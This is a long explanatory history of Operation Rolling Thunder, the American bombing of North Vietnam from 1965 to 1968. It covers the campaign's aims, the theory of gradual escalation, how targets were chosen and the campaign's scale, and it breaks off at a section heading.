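# Operation Rolling Thunder: gradual target expansion and the failure to coerce North Vietnam, 1965–1968

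## What was Rolling Thunder, and what was it meant to achieve?

Operation Rolling Thunder was the sustained American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 2 March 1965 to 31 October 1968, during the Vietnam War. The US Air Force flew most of its missions from bases in Thailand, and the Navy flew from aircraft carriers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The Marine Corps and the South Vietnamese air force flew fewer missions. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting an insurgency in South Vietnam and wanted to keep the South Vietnamese government from falling. They started with minor targets far from the main cities and widened the attacks slowly, on the theory that the prospect of worse damage would persuade the North to give way.

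### South Vietnam in early 1965

The Geneva accords of 1954 ended French rule in Vietnam and left the country divided near the 17th parallel. The communist Democratic Republic of Vietnam (DRV) governed the North from Hanoi. An anti-communist government ruled the South from Saigon, with American money, weapons and military advisers. By the early 1960s Saigon was fighting an insurgency under the National Liberation Front, whose fighters the Americans called the Viet Cong. Hanoi wanted to unify the country under its rule. It sent the insurgents arms, leaders and troops along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths that ran mostly through Laos.

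The American plan was to stop a war in the South by hurting the North, so its success depended largely on how much the insurgency relied on Hanoi, which is still in dispute. Kort (2017), in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*, writes that infiltrators from the North already formed the base of the Viet Cong's armed forces in 1963, and that regular North Vietnamese army units greatly strengthened them during 1964. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, gives the southerners more weight, counting about 250,000 Viet Cong in a total communist force of roughly 300,000 in August 1967. In a later chapter, *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), he argues that many Viet Cong fought because the Saigon regime was corrupt and mistreated the population, and that they would probably have fought on even if bombing had knocked the North out of the war. In the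 spring of 1965, Johnson's civilian and military advisers assumed instead that the Viet Cong could not keep going without Hanoi.

By then the South Vietnamese government was close to collapse. In November 1963 generals had overthrown and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem, with American endorsement. The government changed seven times in 1964, five of them by coup. Diem's successors replaced 35 of the 41 province chiefs, and according to Kort the war effort in the countryside practically fell apart. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes "revolving door" governments and a steep decline in the South Vietnamese army's fortunes by the spring of 1965.

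Maxwell Taylor, a retired general and the US ambassador in Saigon, warned Johnson in January 1965 that the South Vietnamese government might soon fall. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, visited in early February and came home with much the same view. Bundy wrote in his *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which he gave Johnson on 7 February, that without new American action defeat "appears inevitable", probably within the next year or so.

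On the same day, the Viet Cong attacked an American barracks and a helicopter base at Pleiku, in the central highlands. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, another volume of the Pentagon Papers and the fullest record of these months, describes the American response. Johnson sent 49 Navy jets against an army barracks at Dong Hoi, in the southern part of North Vietnam. Three days later the Viet Cong bombed a billet at Qui Nhon, killing 23 Americans, and American and South Vietnamese aircraft struck the North again. The White House had presented the first raid as a reprisal for attacks such as Pleiku, but it justified the second as a response to "continued acts of aggression". Officials deliberately chose this looser phrase so that single reprisals could gradually become a continuing campaign.

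Johnson approved that campaign on 13 February. An attempted coup in Saigon and then bad weather forced the cancellation of the early missions, so the first strike flown was Rolling Thunder V. On 2 March, 104 Air Force planes hit an ammunition depot at Xom Bang, while 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a naval base at Quang Khe. From 19 March the raids followed a weekly programme.

Besides Bundy, the civilians closest to Johnson on the bombing were Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp ran Pacific Command from Hawaii and controlled the forces that carried out the attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, made up of the heads of the armed services and their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, gave military advice in Washington. In North Vietnam, the Politburo of the ruling communist party made the decisions. Its leading members were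 President Ho Chi Minh, party First Secretary Le Duan and Premier Pham Van Dong.

### Three aims in different orders

The plan for bombing grew out of a policy review in late 1964. Its three objectives were to signal American resolve to the communist side, lift morale in the Saigon government, and inflict losses and strain on the North. The third objective included straining the North's capacity to help the Viet Cong, and by April 1965 it mainly meant reducing the flow of men and supplies to the South. Planners hoped these efforts together would improve the American bargaining position enough to allow a settlement on terms short of surrender.

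Nearly all of Johnson's main advisers on Vietnam favoured sustained bombing. They did not agree on what it was for.

Bundy wanted the bombing mainly to affect the South. In the paper attached to his February memorandum, published in part as *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy’s Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, he called influencing Hanoi's will an "important but longer-range purpose". The immediate targets were the minds of the South Vietnamese and of the Viet Cong's cadres. His "overriding reason" for the policy was that people in Vietnam widely doubted that the United States had the will and patience to stay the course. He expected significant aircraft losses and thought it likely that the United States would eventually have to fight the North's whole air defence system. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c* gives a bleaker version of this reasoning, describing bombing as a way to "make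 it look like we tried" and to keep the Saigon government from collapsing until Washington was ready to decide on something further.

Taylor backed Bundy's proposal but reversed its priorities. On 12 February he ranked affecting Hanoi's will first, bolstering morale in Saigon second, and doing physical damage that would reduce the North's ability to support the Viet Cong last. The slow start exasperated him. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) quotes his fear that the campaign had so far seemed to Hanoi like "a few isolated thunderclaps". In mid-March he complained that Washington was paying too much attention to the choice of target. He thought any target would do as long as the attacks kept up their momentum.

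Sharp wanted officials to stop thinking in terms of reprisals for particular enemy actions. He favored steady pressure that would convince Hanoi it would suffer too much to continue its aggression, and he advised against early talks. The Joint Chiefs went further. They believed that only a dramatic and forceful attack would move Hanoi, and they were confident that it would. The civilians who preferred the gradual approach had much less faith in bombing of any kind. In one assessment, they saw only "some faint hope" that it would really improve the situation.

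These differences affected both how the bombing had to be carried out and how officials judged it. A raid meant to hearten Saigon had to be visible, and it helped if it came soon after a Viet Cong attack. Pressure on Hanoi had to climb towards things its leaders valued. Cutting supply lines meant hitting the same bridges and railways repeatedly, whatever the political effect. By the end of March, after a month of bombing, the Americans in Saigon thought the strikes had raised morale, at least temporarily, but officials in Washington saw no sign of "give" in Hanoi. That was a modest success by Bundy's February ranking and a failure by Taylor's. Bundy was soon dissatisfied too, and by early April he was urging Johnson to shift the main American effort to the ground war in the South.

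The official emphasis also shifted. At the end of March the Joint Chiefs proposed a 12-week programme to destroy supply routes rather than break Hanoi's will. McNamara and Johnson declined to approve so many weeks in advance, but they did turn the attacks towards transport. In late April Rusk publicly named interdiction and punishment as the purposes of the bombing, and McNamara explained the interdiction effort to reporters with maps and charts. After Johnson decided in July to send many more troops, the bombing served mainly to support them by putting a "ceiling" on the size of the war the communist forces could fight.

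Johnson also had aims that he could achieve only by limiting his use of force, which Clodfelter calls negative objectives. He wanted to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war, protect his domestic reforms, and avoid looking like a bully to the rest of the world. Clodfelter judges that these aims often mattered to Johnson at least as much as the survival of South Vietnam.

### The terms for what Washington was attempting

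Strategists define *coercion* as the use of threats or limited force to make an opponent choose to change its behaviour. Hanoi could keep fighting after every raid, so the bombing could succeed as coercion only if its leaders chose to stop fighting. An invasion that occupied all of North Vietnam would have removed that choice.

*Compellence* is the economist Thomas Schelling's word for coercion that aims to make an opponent act or stop acting, whereas deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting. In August 1964, after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, US aircraft bombed North Vietnamese patrol-boat bases. Washington presented those strikes as a single demonstration that nobody could attack American forces with impunity. This was deterrence, because Hanoi could comply by doing nothing. Rolling Thunder was compellence, and the demands were much greater. Taylor's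 terms for ending it, in February 1965, were that Hanoi cease its intervention, that the Viet Cong end the insurgency, and that both return to the international agreements of 1954 and 1962.

Compellence is difficult because the pressure has to last until the opponent complies, and talks may begin well before that. Before the campaign started, Taylor asked in his *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State* how the United States could keep up the threat of reprisals during negotiations, so that Hanoi would not stall and enjoy a ceasefire in practice. He admitted that he had no sure answer.

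Coercion can work through punishment or denial. *Punishment* makes resistance more damaging to the opponent. Examples are Sharp's argument about prohibitive cost and an early April 1965 proposal by Walt Rostow, then a State Department official, to knock out North Vietnam's electric power and halt its urban industry. *Denial* removes the opponent's means of winning, so that further effort looks pointless. The reference entry *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara* reprints part of a July 1965 memorandum in which McNamara stated an aim that closely fits denial: to show Hanoi and the Viet Cong "that the odds are against their winning".

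*Interdiction* is a narrower term for attacks that cut the movement of troops and supplies. Sharp's plan of 21 March 1965 called for intensive strikes to break the transport network in depth, especially south of the 20th parallel. Regular patrols would then attack any remaining traffic and repair work. Interdiction serves denial if it weakens the forces being supplied. It can also punish, since every lost truck and bridge costs something to replace. American officials in 1965 often had both effects in mind.

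### Scale and losses

The sortie counts are solid. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and an attack sortie is a flight sent to strike something on the ground. Thompson (2000), in *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history, gives figures for each calendar year:

| Year | Air Force | Navy and Marine Corps | Total attack sorties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | 11,599 | 13,677 | 25,276 |
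| 1966 | 44,762 | 36,289 | 81,051 |
| 1967 | 55,680 | 51,259 | 106,939 |
| 1968 | 41,743 | 51,174 | 92,917 |
| Total | 153,784 | 152,399 | 306,183 |

*Rolling Thunder* (Cox, 2018), a summary from the Navy's history office, gives the same totals for the two groups. The Air & Space Forces Association's count is nearly the same, with 304,000 sorties by fighters and 2,380 by B-52 heavy bombers. When escorts, reconnaissance and other support are counted along with attack sorties, the Air Force alone flew about 282,500 sorties over North Vietnam in those four years.

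The tonnage is less certain. Cox gives 864,000 tons of bombs and missiles for the campaign, compared with 653,000 tons in the Korean War and 503,000 in the Pacific theatre of the Second World War. Airman magazine's *Forward From Vietnam* gives 643,000 bombs, but Library of War's *Operation Rolling Thunder* gives the same number in tons. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because Thompson puts the total for North Vietnam at only about 800,000 tons for the whole war, including the heavy bombing of 1972. His figures imply that B-52s dropped about 100,000 tons on the North in 1972, more than two-thirds of the Air Force's tonnage there that year. Subtracting the Air Force's 1972 tonnage and a rough allowance for the Navy's leaves 600,000 to 700,000 tons for Rolling Thunder. On any of these counts, the North received a small share of the roughly eight million tons dropped on Southeast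 Asia, while South Vietnam, which the United States was defending, received half.

Clodfelter counts 921 American aircraft lost during the campaign, 326 of them in 1967. Airman magazine rounds the total to 900, while the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation ROLLING THUNDER Begins the Sustained Bombing of North Vietnam* says almost 1,000, with nearly as many aviators killed, missing or captured. Clodfelter's figure is roughly one aircraft for every 330 attack sorties. Thompson points out that the United States lost far fewer aircraft per sortie in Southeast Asia than in any earlier air war, but flew so many sorties that the total was still large.

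Estimates of the number of people killed in North Vietnam are rougher. Clodfelter gives 52,000 civilians out of a population of 18 million, and Thompson attributes a figure of about 50,000 to American intelligence.

Historians still disagree about why the campaign failed, but almost all agree that it did. Kort, who is sympathetic to the view that a different strategy could have worked, reports that historians on both sides accept that the bombing neither forced Hanoi to negotiate on American terms nor cut infiltration enough to matter. The Air & Space Forces Association, which blames the failure on the restrictions placed on the airmen, agrees on both points. In January 1968, after almost three years of bombing, the communist forces had enough men and supplies in the South to launch the Tet Offensive, their largest attack of the war up to then. Hanoi agreed to talks later that year, after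 Johnson had stopped the bombing north of the 19th parallel, but a settlement took close to four more years.

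## Why did officials expect slow escalation to work?

Officials who favored starting small argued that a government gives way to protect what it still has. If American aircraft destroyed everything of value in North Vietnam in the first month, Hanoi would have nothing left to save by ending the war, whereas limited bombing with a clear threat of more would let its leaders protect the rest by changing course. A working group of officials from several departments presented this reasoning to Johnson in late November 1964. According to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, they considered the prospect of greater pressure at least as important as any damage done. They thought Hanoi might stop while it was still able to continue, if it foresaw greater losses than it had expected.

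### Schelling and the power to hurt

Schelling set out the theory behind this kind of bargaining in *Arms and Influence*. *Airpower and Gradual Escalation* (Huggins 2000), a thesis by an Air Force intelligence officer, reconstructs the argument from Schelling's books and correspondence with him.

Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. He wrote that the power to hurt "is most successful when held in reserve", because the threat of further damage gives someone a reason to yield.

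For this kind of coercion to succeed, the two sides need some common interest, if only in avoiding further damage, or they have nothing to bargain over. The threatened harm has to outweigh the cost of giving in, and the opponent has to believe the threat. He also needs some assurance that complying will end the pain and not bring new demands. Finally, he needs time, because governments have to rearrange their politics and bureaucracies before they can reverse a policy, and they look for a way to do it without seeming too submissive. Schelling concluded that diplomacy might require a slower pace than a purely military plan.

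Thomas Schelling's ideal compellent action does little harm if the opponent complies and great harm if he does not. It gives the opponent enough time to comply. The side that starts it cannot call it off, but it stops automatically when the opponent gives in.

Slow bombing fits some of Schelling's description well, but his ideal action gets much of its force from being automatic, and Johnson's advisers wanted nearly the opposite. A position paper of 29 November 1964, which Huggins quotes, recommended gradual pressure because it would leave the United States free at any time "to proceed or not, to escalate or not". The following February, Taylor asked for actions that were "controllable and optional to maximum degree possible". A president's freedom to stop at any time makes the policy safer, but it also weakens the threat.

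It was also doubtful that Washington and Hanoi had a common interest, and Schelling admitted that his theory breaks down without one. The Pentagon Papers judged that, from Hanoi's perspective, the American terms amounted to a demand for surrender.

### How far his ideas reached the planners

Schelling's link to the bombing was mainly through his friend John McNaughton, a professor at Harvard Law School. When Kennedy took office, Paul Nitze, who was to run international security affairs at the Pentagon, offered Schelling a job as his deputy for arms control. Schelling declined and recommended McNaughton, who later took over Nitze's post and drafted many of McNamara's papers on Vietnam. Huggins, drawing on Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, writes that McNaughton turned to Schelling's theories when McNamara asked him for options. Huggins sees their influence in the November position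 paper, with its "steady, deliberate approach" and its emphasis on watching for any sign of yielding.

Schelling himself told Huggins in 2000 that he did not know whether his writing had influenced policy, and that McNaughton was the only one of his friends in government who had ever asked him for advice on Vietnam. *Arms and Influence* came out in 1966, a year after the bombing began, so the planners of 1964 could have known its argument only from conversation or from earlier work such as *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

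Similar ideas were common in Washington by then. Taylor had argued in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1959) for "flexible response", the ability to answer any attack with force suited to the situation instead of relying on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. Kennedy read the book and later made Taylor chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Herman Kahn, a former RAND Corporation analyst, was describing crises as an escalation ladder with 44 rungs. McNaughton probably brought some of Schelling's ideas to people who already thought along the same lines. The evidence doesn't support Huggins's stronger conclusion that Schelling directly influenced the administration.

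Johnson would probably have been interested in bargaining even without the influence of theorists. He had run the Senate by offering colleagues rewards and threatening them with punishments, and he later described his bombs as "political resources for negotiating a peace".

### Cuba, Korea and the hostage

McNamara had in mind the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Kennedy administration persuaded the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba without an American attack. According to Huggins, who follows the historian H. R. McMaster, McNamara drew two lessons from it. The first was that the president should control the use of force closely from Washington, since a crisis between nuclear powers could get out of hand quickly. The second was that a government could keep a crisis under control and show its opponent what it wanted by raising the pressure slowly.

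The lesson of the Cuban missile crisis did not apply easily to Vietnam. In 1962 Washington had asked Moscow to remove weapons from Cuba, an ally, but by 1965 it was asking Hanoi to give up a war to unify its own country. The missile crisis had also been less controlled than it looked. Thirty years later Fidel Castro told McNamara that if the Americans had invaded, he would have agreed to the use of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons against them. McNamara said Kennedy's team had not known this.

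Korea, where Chinese troops had entered the fighting in 1950, was the more painful memory for officials worried about a wider war. At a White House meeting on 10 February 1965, George Ball, the under secretary of state, described how it might happen again. John McCone, then director of the CIA, recorded Ball's argument in *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1965). Ball expected North Vietnam's MiG fighters to attack the American bombers, which would force the United States to destroy their bases. China would then send MiGs from airfields on its own side of the border, and the Americans would have to bomb those airfields too. McCone thought organised Chinese units were unlikely to enter the war at this stage, but he said that the United States had to prepare for it, and Johnson agreed.

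The Joint Chiefs considered the danger manageable. In a paper they sent McNamara the next day, they saw a "fair chance" that China would send limited numbers of "volunteers" into North Vietnam or Laos as the attacks grew, and about even odds that Moscow would supply some surface-to-air missiles. But nobody could say which target would bring China into the war, and evidence of Beijing's intentions emerged only after the war. On 24 February American diplomats in Warsaw assured the Chinese that the United States had no aggressive intentions towards North Vietnam.

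Besides persuading Hanoi, slow escalation was also meant to let Johnson watch for a Chinese reaction after each step. If China threatened to retaliate, he explained afterwards, "we'd have plenty of time to ease off the bombing". Even a president who did not believe Schelling's theory could have chosen the same pace for this reason.

Gradual escalation was meant to pressure Hanoi without provoking China, but these purposes conflicted. The United States was threatening to eventually destroy North Vietnam's industry and the area around its capital. Johnson was holding back from those same targets partly because he feared how China would respond, and the more he feared this, the harder it was to make the threat believable.

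At a conference in Honolulu on 20 April 1965, McNamara, Taylor, Sharp and other officials agreed that they should not "kill the hostage" by destroying the valuable assets around Hanoi, mainly North Vietnam's small industrial base. The argument was that North Vietnam's leaders had a reason to negotiate while the industry survived, and that destroying it would use up the United States' best threat. The officials also agreed that continuing strikes at the current level provided enough pressure.

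A threat to destroy something works only if the other side cares enough about it. Schelling wrote that "one needs to know what an adversary treasures and what scares him". Huggins adds that a government may be impossible to compel if it values nothing more than the goal it is being told to abandon. American planners assumed that Hanoi's leaders would not sacrifice the factories and power plants they had built since 1954. In their planning papers, they wrote much more about the weight and timing of the attacks than about whether this assumption was right.

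### The 94 targets and the Joint Chiefs' alternative

The military had been preparing a different campaign. In March 1964 Johnson authorised planning for pressure on North Vietnam, and Pacific Command produced OPLAN 37-64. The plan had three phases: attacks on infiltration routes in Laos, then tit-for-tat strikes on the North, and finally increasingly severe bombing. South Vietnamese aircraft were supposed to carry out most of the attacks, with American help.

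The plan came with a list of targets, informally called the "94 Target List". Planners chose them on three criteria:

- reducing North Vietnam's support for communist operations in Laos and South Vietnam;
- limiting its ability to attack those two countries directly;
- damaging its capacity to continue "as an industrially viable state".

The list gave detailed characteristics of each target and the damage that attacks of various scales could do. It became the basic reference for later planning. Under the third criterion, the military had listed for destruction much the same industry that participants at the Honolulu conference wanted to preserve as a hostage.

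On 1 November 1964, days before the presidential election, Viet Cong mortars hit the American air base at Bien Hoa. They killed five Americans and destroyed or damaged 27 of 30 B-57 bombers, which Washington had sent there to show Hanoi how easily it could attack the North. The Joint Chiefs proposed a large air campaign in response. For the first 24 to 36 hours, aircraft would strike in Laos and fly reconnaissance over the southern part of North Vietnam, while troops arrived to guard American bases and American families left Saigon. Over the next three days, B-52s would bomb Phuc Yen, the main airfield near Hanoi, and other strikes would hit the remaining airfields and the big fuel stores around Hanoi and Haiphong. After that, the bombers would attack the rest of the 94 targets.

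This plan would have hit some of the most sensitive targets in North Vietnam within about five days. Johnson turned it down. He had campaigned on the slogan "we are not going North" and wanted a thorough review of the alternatives first.

The review's working group, under Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy, recommended escalating in two phases. Phase I would last about 30 days and add modestly to the existing pressure, mostly in Laos. Phase II, a bombing campaign of perhaps two to six months, would begin with infiltration targets south of the 19th parallel and move gradually north. It could eventually expand to include all major military-related targets, the mining of ports and a naval blockade. The United States would pause to explore a settlement if Hanoi showed signs of yielding.

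The Joint Chiefs dissented because they thought the plan did not clearly provide for the kinds of pressure that could achieve American aims. They wanted intensive strikes from the start, using "the maximum practicable conventional military power in a short time". Even the civilians' plan could have reached most of the important targets within six months, whereas the campaign Johnson ran lasted three and a half years.

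Johnson approved the working group's approach on 1 December but set no timetable, and Phase II was to wait until the Saigon government had become considerably more stable. Taylor returned to Saigon with instructions to offer the bombing as an incentive for the government to "pull itself together".

### The decision of February 1965

South Vietnam's leaders did not unite, and by February 1965 the reasoning had reversed. Officials had first planned bombing as a reward for a stable government in Saigon, but now they expected it to help create one. Bundy told Johnson that the government "need be no stronger than it is today" for reprisals to begin.

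The annex to Bundy's memorandum of 7 February set out how "sustained reprisal" would work. At first, American and South Vietnamese aircraft would answer highly visible attacks such as Pleiku. Later, the two governments could publish weekly lists of Viet Cong outrages and stop matching each raid to an incident. The bombing would start at a low level, increase only gradually, and decrease if Viet Cong violence visibly fell.

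Bundy insisted that the bombing be continuous. If Washington retaliated only for spectacular attacks, the Communists could escape the bombing by giving up a small part of their programme. To stop a continuous campaign, they would have to give up enough for the pacification effort in the South to succeed. He also wanted as little publicity as possible, so that Hanoi could more easily change its position. The campaign was always to hold out "a prospect of worse to come".

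Much of Bundy's approach matches Schelling's conditions. He kept further damage in reserve, promised relief if the Viet Cong showed restraint, and tried to leave Hanoi a dignified way out. He wanted Washington to make clear at every stage that it was not trying to destroy or conquer North Vietnam.

Taylor's version, sent from Saigon the same week, ordered its aims differently and also set a different rule for escalation. Bundy tied the level of bombing to the level of Viet Cong violence. Taylor suggested that each week should include some new act, so that Hanoi's leaders would see "a vision of inevitable, ultimate destruction" unless they changed their ways. If Viet Cong attacks had continued at a steady rate, Bundy's rule would have kept the bombing roughly steady, while Taylor's would have made it heavier every week.

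Bundy and Taylor also disagreed about what North Vietnam would have to do before the United States eased the bombing. Bundy was willing to reduce the strikes after a visible drop in violence, while Taylor wanted the North to meet all his terms. In return, the United States would again observe the 1954 accords' limits on its military personnel in the South, and Saigon would discuss trade with the North and offer an amnesty to Viet Cong who laid down their arms.

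Johnson did not choose between them in his decision of 13 February. The cable informing Taylor put pacification in the South first and "a program of measured and limited air action" against military targets south of the 19th parallel "until further notice" second. The White House expected attacks once or twice a week, on two or three targets each time. The cable did not specify how fast the campaign would grow or what would make it grow.

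Even the people closest to the decision were unsure what Johnson had decided. After the meeting on 10 February, Bundy said that the president had "turned the corner" towards continuing operations, but McCone suspected that the bombing would lapse if the Viet Cong did nothing serious for two or three weeks. On 16 February Bundy wrote to Johnson that McNamara had repeatedly said he "simply has to know what the policy is" so that he could give his orders.

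Johnson did not want to announce a major change of policy. He crossed out a phrase in Bundy's draft wording for allied governments that confined the air strikes to the southern part of North Vietnam. Two days later, a cable to American embassies referred to action "whenever and wherever necessary". Johnson left himself room to expand the bombing without saying when he would. This made political sense, but the strategy relied on Hanoi understanding a threat that his own secretary of defense had trouble defining.

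### How much bombing would be enough?

None of these papers estimated how much damage it would take to change Hanoi's mind. Huggins offers a simple way to think about the question, adapted from earlier work on deterrence. A government that weighs its options rationally will comply when

costs of resisting − benefits of resisting > costs of complying − benefits of complying.

Bombing increases the losses Hanoi suffers by resisting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hanoi values the chance of winning the South at 100. Giving in would bring losses of 60, from lost prestige and abandoned allies, and benefits of 10, for a net loss of 50. Resisting becomes worse than giving in only when the losses from resisting exceed 150, because the chance of winning offsets 100 of them.

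If each round of bombing does damage worth 10, fifteen rounds bring the total to exactly 150, which is not quite enough. Hanoi complies after the sixteenth. Now suppose that its allies make good 6 of every 10. Each round has a net cost of only 4, and it takes 38 rounds to pass the same threshold. The other terms matter too:

| Invented case | Costs must exceed | Net cost per round | Rounds needed |
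| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 150 | 10 | 16 |
| Allies replace 6 of every 10 | 150 | 4 | 38 |
| Benefit of complying rises from 10 to 40 | 120 | 10 | 13 |
| Benefit of resisting rises from 100 to 130 | 180 | 10 | 19 |

Johnson tried something like the third case on 7 April 1965, when he proposed a billion-dollar American investment in developing the Mekong basin that might include North Vietnam. Premier Pham Van Dong dismissed it as a "carrot". The fourth case resembles the situation when the campaign began. The Saigon government was falling apart, so continuing to fight looked more promising to Hanoi than it had a year earlier.

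The table treats damage as a running total, but a calculating government would weigh only the damage it expected in future, since complying would not bring back the bridges it had already lost. Advocates of slow escalation could therefore hope to need far fewer than sixteen rounds. If Hanoi became certain after two or three that the rest would follow, it would have reason to give way then.

The result then depends on how strongly Hanoi believes the threat. If its industry were worth 200 on the same invented scale, threatening to destroy it would be enough only if Hanoi put the chance of losing it above three in four. Huggins also warns that any one term can outweigh the others. If unification were worth 1,000 to Hanoi instead of 100, the costs of resisting would have to exceed 1,050, and it is hard to see what American bombers could have threatened that Hanoi valued that much.

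### Doubts and warnings

Bundy wrote that he could not estimate the odds of success accurately and that they "may be somewhere between 25% and 75%". He thought the policy was worth trying anyway, because even a failed campaign would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could, and would make other governments think harder before backing guerrilla wars. He also thought the lift to morale in the South might wear off. In late January McNaughton had written a memorandum that was pessimistic about the South, but McNamara, in pencilled notes on it, was more optimistic about what air strikes could do.

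So "expected to work" is too strong for many of the civilian officials. They expected South Vietnam to fall if they did nothing, and bombing seemed a much smaller loss than defeat. Bundy's argument for bombing would have held even at his lowest estimate of its chance of success. But it was a reason to try bombing, with little guidance for Johnson on what to do if the first few months produced no result.

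The administration had already tried a verbal threat. On 18 June 1964 Blair Seaborn, a Canadian diplomat on the commission that supervised the Geneva accords, gave Pham Van Dong a carefully prepared American warning of the destruction that North Vietnam risked. The two met again on 15 August, days after the first American air raids. The Pentagon Papers conclude that Dong fully understood the warning and was "utterly unintimidated".

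The intelligence agencies at first gave Johnson a more encouraging forecast, but they had largely abandoned it within four months. On 18 February 1965, after the campaign had been approved but before it began, they estimated that sustained attacks would probably lead Hanoi to seek a respite rather than intensify the struggle in the South. By 22 April they thought Hanoi would hold to its goal of military victory unless the United States either greatly increased the bombing or sent in combat troops. An estimate of 2 June was pessimistic that Hanoi would negotiate to get relief from the bombing.

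McCone changed his view over the same period. On 10 February he had pressed for a sustained programme against the southern part of North Vietnam and predicted that it would make Hanoi reappraise its support for the Viet Cong. By 2 April Johnson was ready to let American troops go on the offensive in the South, while the bombing continued at "roughly the present slowly ascending tempo". McCone circulated a dissent arguing that the decision on troops was right only if the air strikes were heavy enough "really to hurt the North Vietnamese". He repeated the objection in a last memorandum to Johnson on 28 April, as he was leaving the CIA.

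McCone objected that Johnson was committing soldiers to a war while using too little air power to affect the enemy's decisions. Johnson asked McCone's successor, Admiral William Raborn, for his opinion. On 6 May, Raborn agreed that the bombing had not yet hurt the North and that it would take much more to bring Hanoi to the negotiating table. He advised pausing the bombing first, to test Hanoi's intentions and win support abroad, and then starting the intensive air campaign he believed would be necessary.

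## Who chose the targets, and by what procedure?

Johnson personally decided which fixed targets American aircraft could attack in North Vietnam. These were named installations, such as power plants, fuel depots and major bridges. Each proposal went through military staffs in Saigon, Hawaii and Washington, then McNamara's civilian staff and the State Department, before it reached him. Most sorties, however, were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots patrolled roads, railways and rivers and attacked what they found. Washington set the area and the rules for these flights, and the airmen chose what to hit.

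### From Saigon to the Pentagon

The first proposals came from the commands whose pilots would fly the missions: Seventh Air Force, based outside Saigon, and Task Force 77, the Navy's carriers in the Gulf of Tonkin. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982), by an Army lawyer who severely criticized the White House's restrictions, gives the most detailed account of the steps that followed. A committee from the two commands coordinated their proposals, which then went through the Air Force and Navy headquarters for the Pacific to Admiral Sharp at Pacific Command. Sharp's staff did its own review and sent a list to the Joint Chiefs.

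Thompson writes that Sharp repeatedly requested the same forbidden targets, which helped to lengthen the approved list but did not endear him to his civilian superiors. The Pentagon Papers report that in January 1967 Sharp proposed destroying most of the military and industrial base around Hanoi and Haiphong, including seven power plants, ten war-supporting industries and twenty transport facilities. The next bombing programme contained no new category of target, according to the chronology in the Pentagon Papers' *Air War in the North*.

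The Joint Chiefs in Washington kept the most important target list. At the start of the war the Defense Intelligence Agency knew of about 5,000 possible targets in North Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs picked 82 of them and added twelve stretches of road and railway to make the original list of 94. By July 1965 the list had about 250 targets, 117 south of the 20th parallel and 132 north of it, according to Project CHECO, the Air Force's wartime series of studies on its operations in Southeast Asia. Thompson calls it as much a "no-fire" list as a target list, because it named the places Johnson was most reluctant to approve for attack. Pacific Command and Seventh Air Force numbered the targets differently on their own lists, so a single target could have four identification numbers.

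The Joint Chiefs sometimes left out targets that they expected the White House to refuse, so that they could press harder for others. They therefore omitted Phuc Yen, the main MiG base near Hanoi, from some of their weekly lists in 1965 and early 1966, although Sharp always included it. In August 1967 McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that the base had sometimes been left off the recommended list because the MiGs were inactive and a strike would have accomplished nothing. Parks finds this "somewhat disingenuous" and points out that MiGs shot down four American fighters in the nine months McNamara cited. He also writes that Washington gave the Joint Chiefs and the commands below them no reason when it rejected a target. They had to guess which targets it might approve, and McNamara could then cite their guesses as military advice.

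### The tyre factory

McNamara handed the Joint Chiefs' list to the Pentagon's office of International Security Affairs, where civilian staff reassessed every target. McNaughton ran the office until Paul Warnke succeeded him. Parks illustrates the staff's method with a factory that made 11,000 tyres a year in North Vietnam, which had 15,000 trucks on its supply routes.

The military planners wanted to bomb the tyre factory because the trucks carrying supplies south needed tyres, and North Vietnam had few in stock and could hardly absorb the loss of production. McNaughton's office considered the factory apart from the transport system. It made only about thirty tyres a day, far fewer than any American manufacturer, so it seemed hardly worth a raid. McNamara used the same example in his Senate testimony.

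Both sides were describing the same output, since 11,000 tyres a year is thirty a day. The comparison with American factories was irrelevant, because North Vietnam had far fewer trucks than the United States. But the military case also depended on how many tyres the trucks wore out, which Parks does not report. If each truck ran on six tyres, the fleet had 90,000 in use, and the factory could replace about one in eight of them each year. It could have met the whole demand only if a tyre lasted around eight years, which is hard to believe on bombed dirt roads. On that assumption, North Vietnam was already importing most of its tyres, and losing the factory would have meant importing 11,000 more a year. Looking at the whole system was the better method, but it would not necessarily have shown that the factory was a vital target.

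McNaughton's office also raised the military's estimates of civilian casualties and aircraft losses, without consulting the military's targeting experts or letting the Joint Chiefs appeal. The casualty estimates differed partly because the Joint Chiefs counted civilians likely to die near the target, while the office also included those working inside it. Parks objects that the law of war does not protect workers in a military target while they are there. He is right about the law, but Johnson also worried about how a raid would look abroad, and factory workers' deaths mattered for that too.

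After McNamara approved the revised list, State Department officials checked whether any of the strikes would interfere with a peace initiative, and whether the list as a whole suited Johnson's wish to induce a settlement rather than force one. Rusk and McNamara then settled their differences before sending the list to the White House. For example, the Joint Chiefs proposed 24 new targets in late November 1967, and by 16 December the two secretaries had agreed on only ten.

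### Lunch with the president

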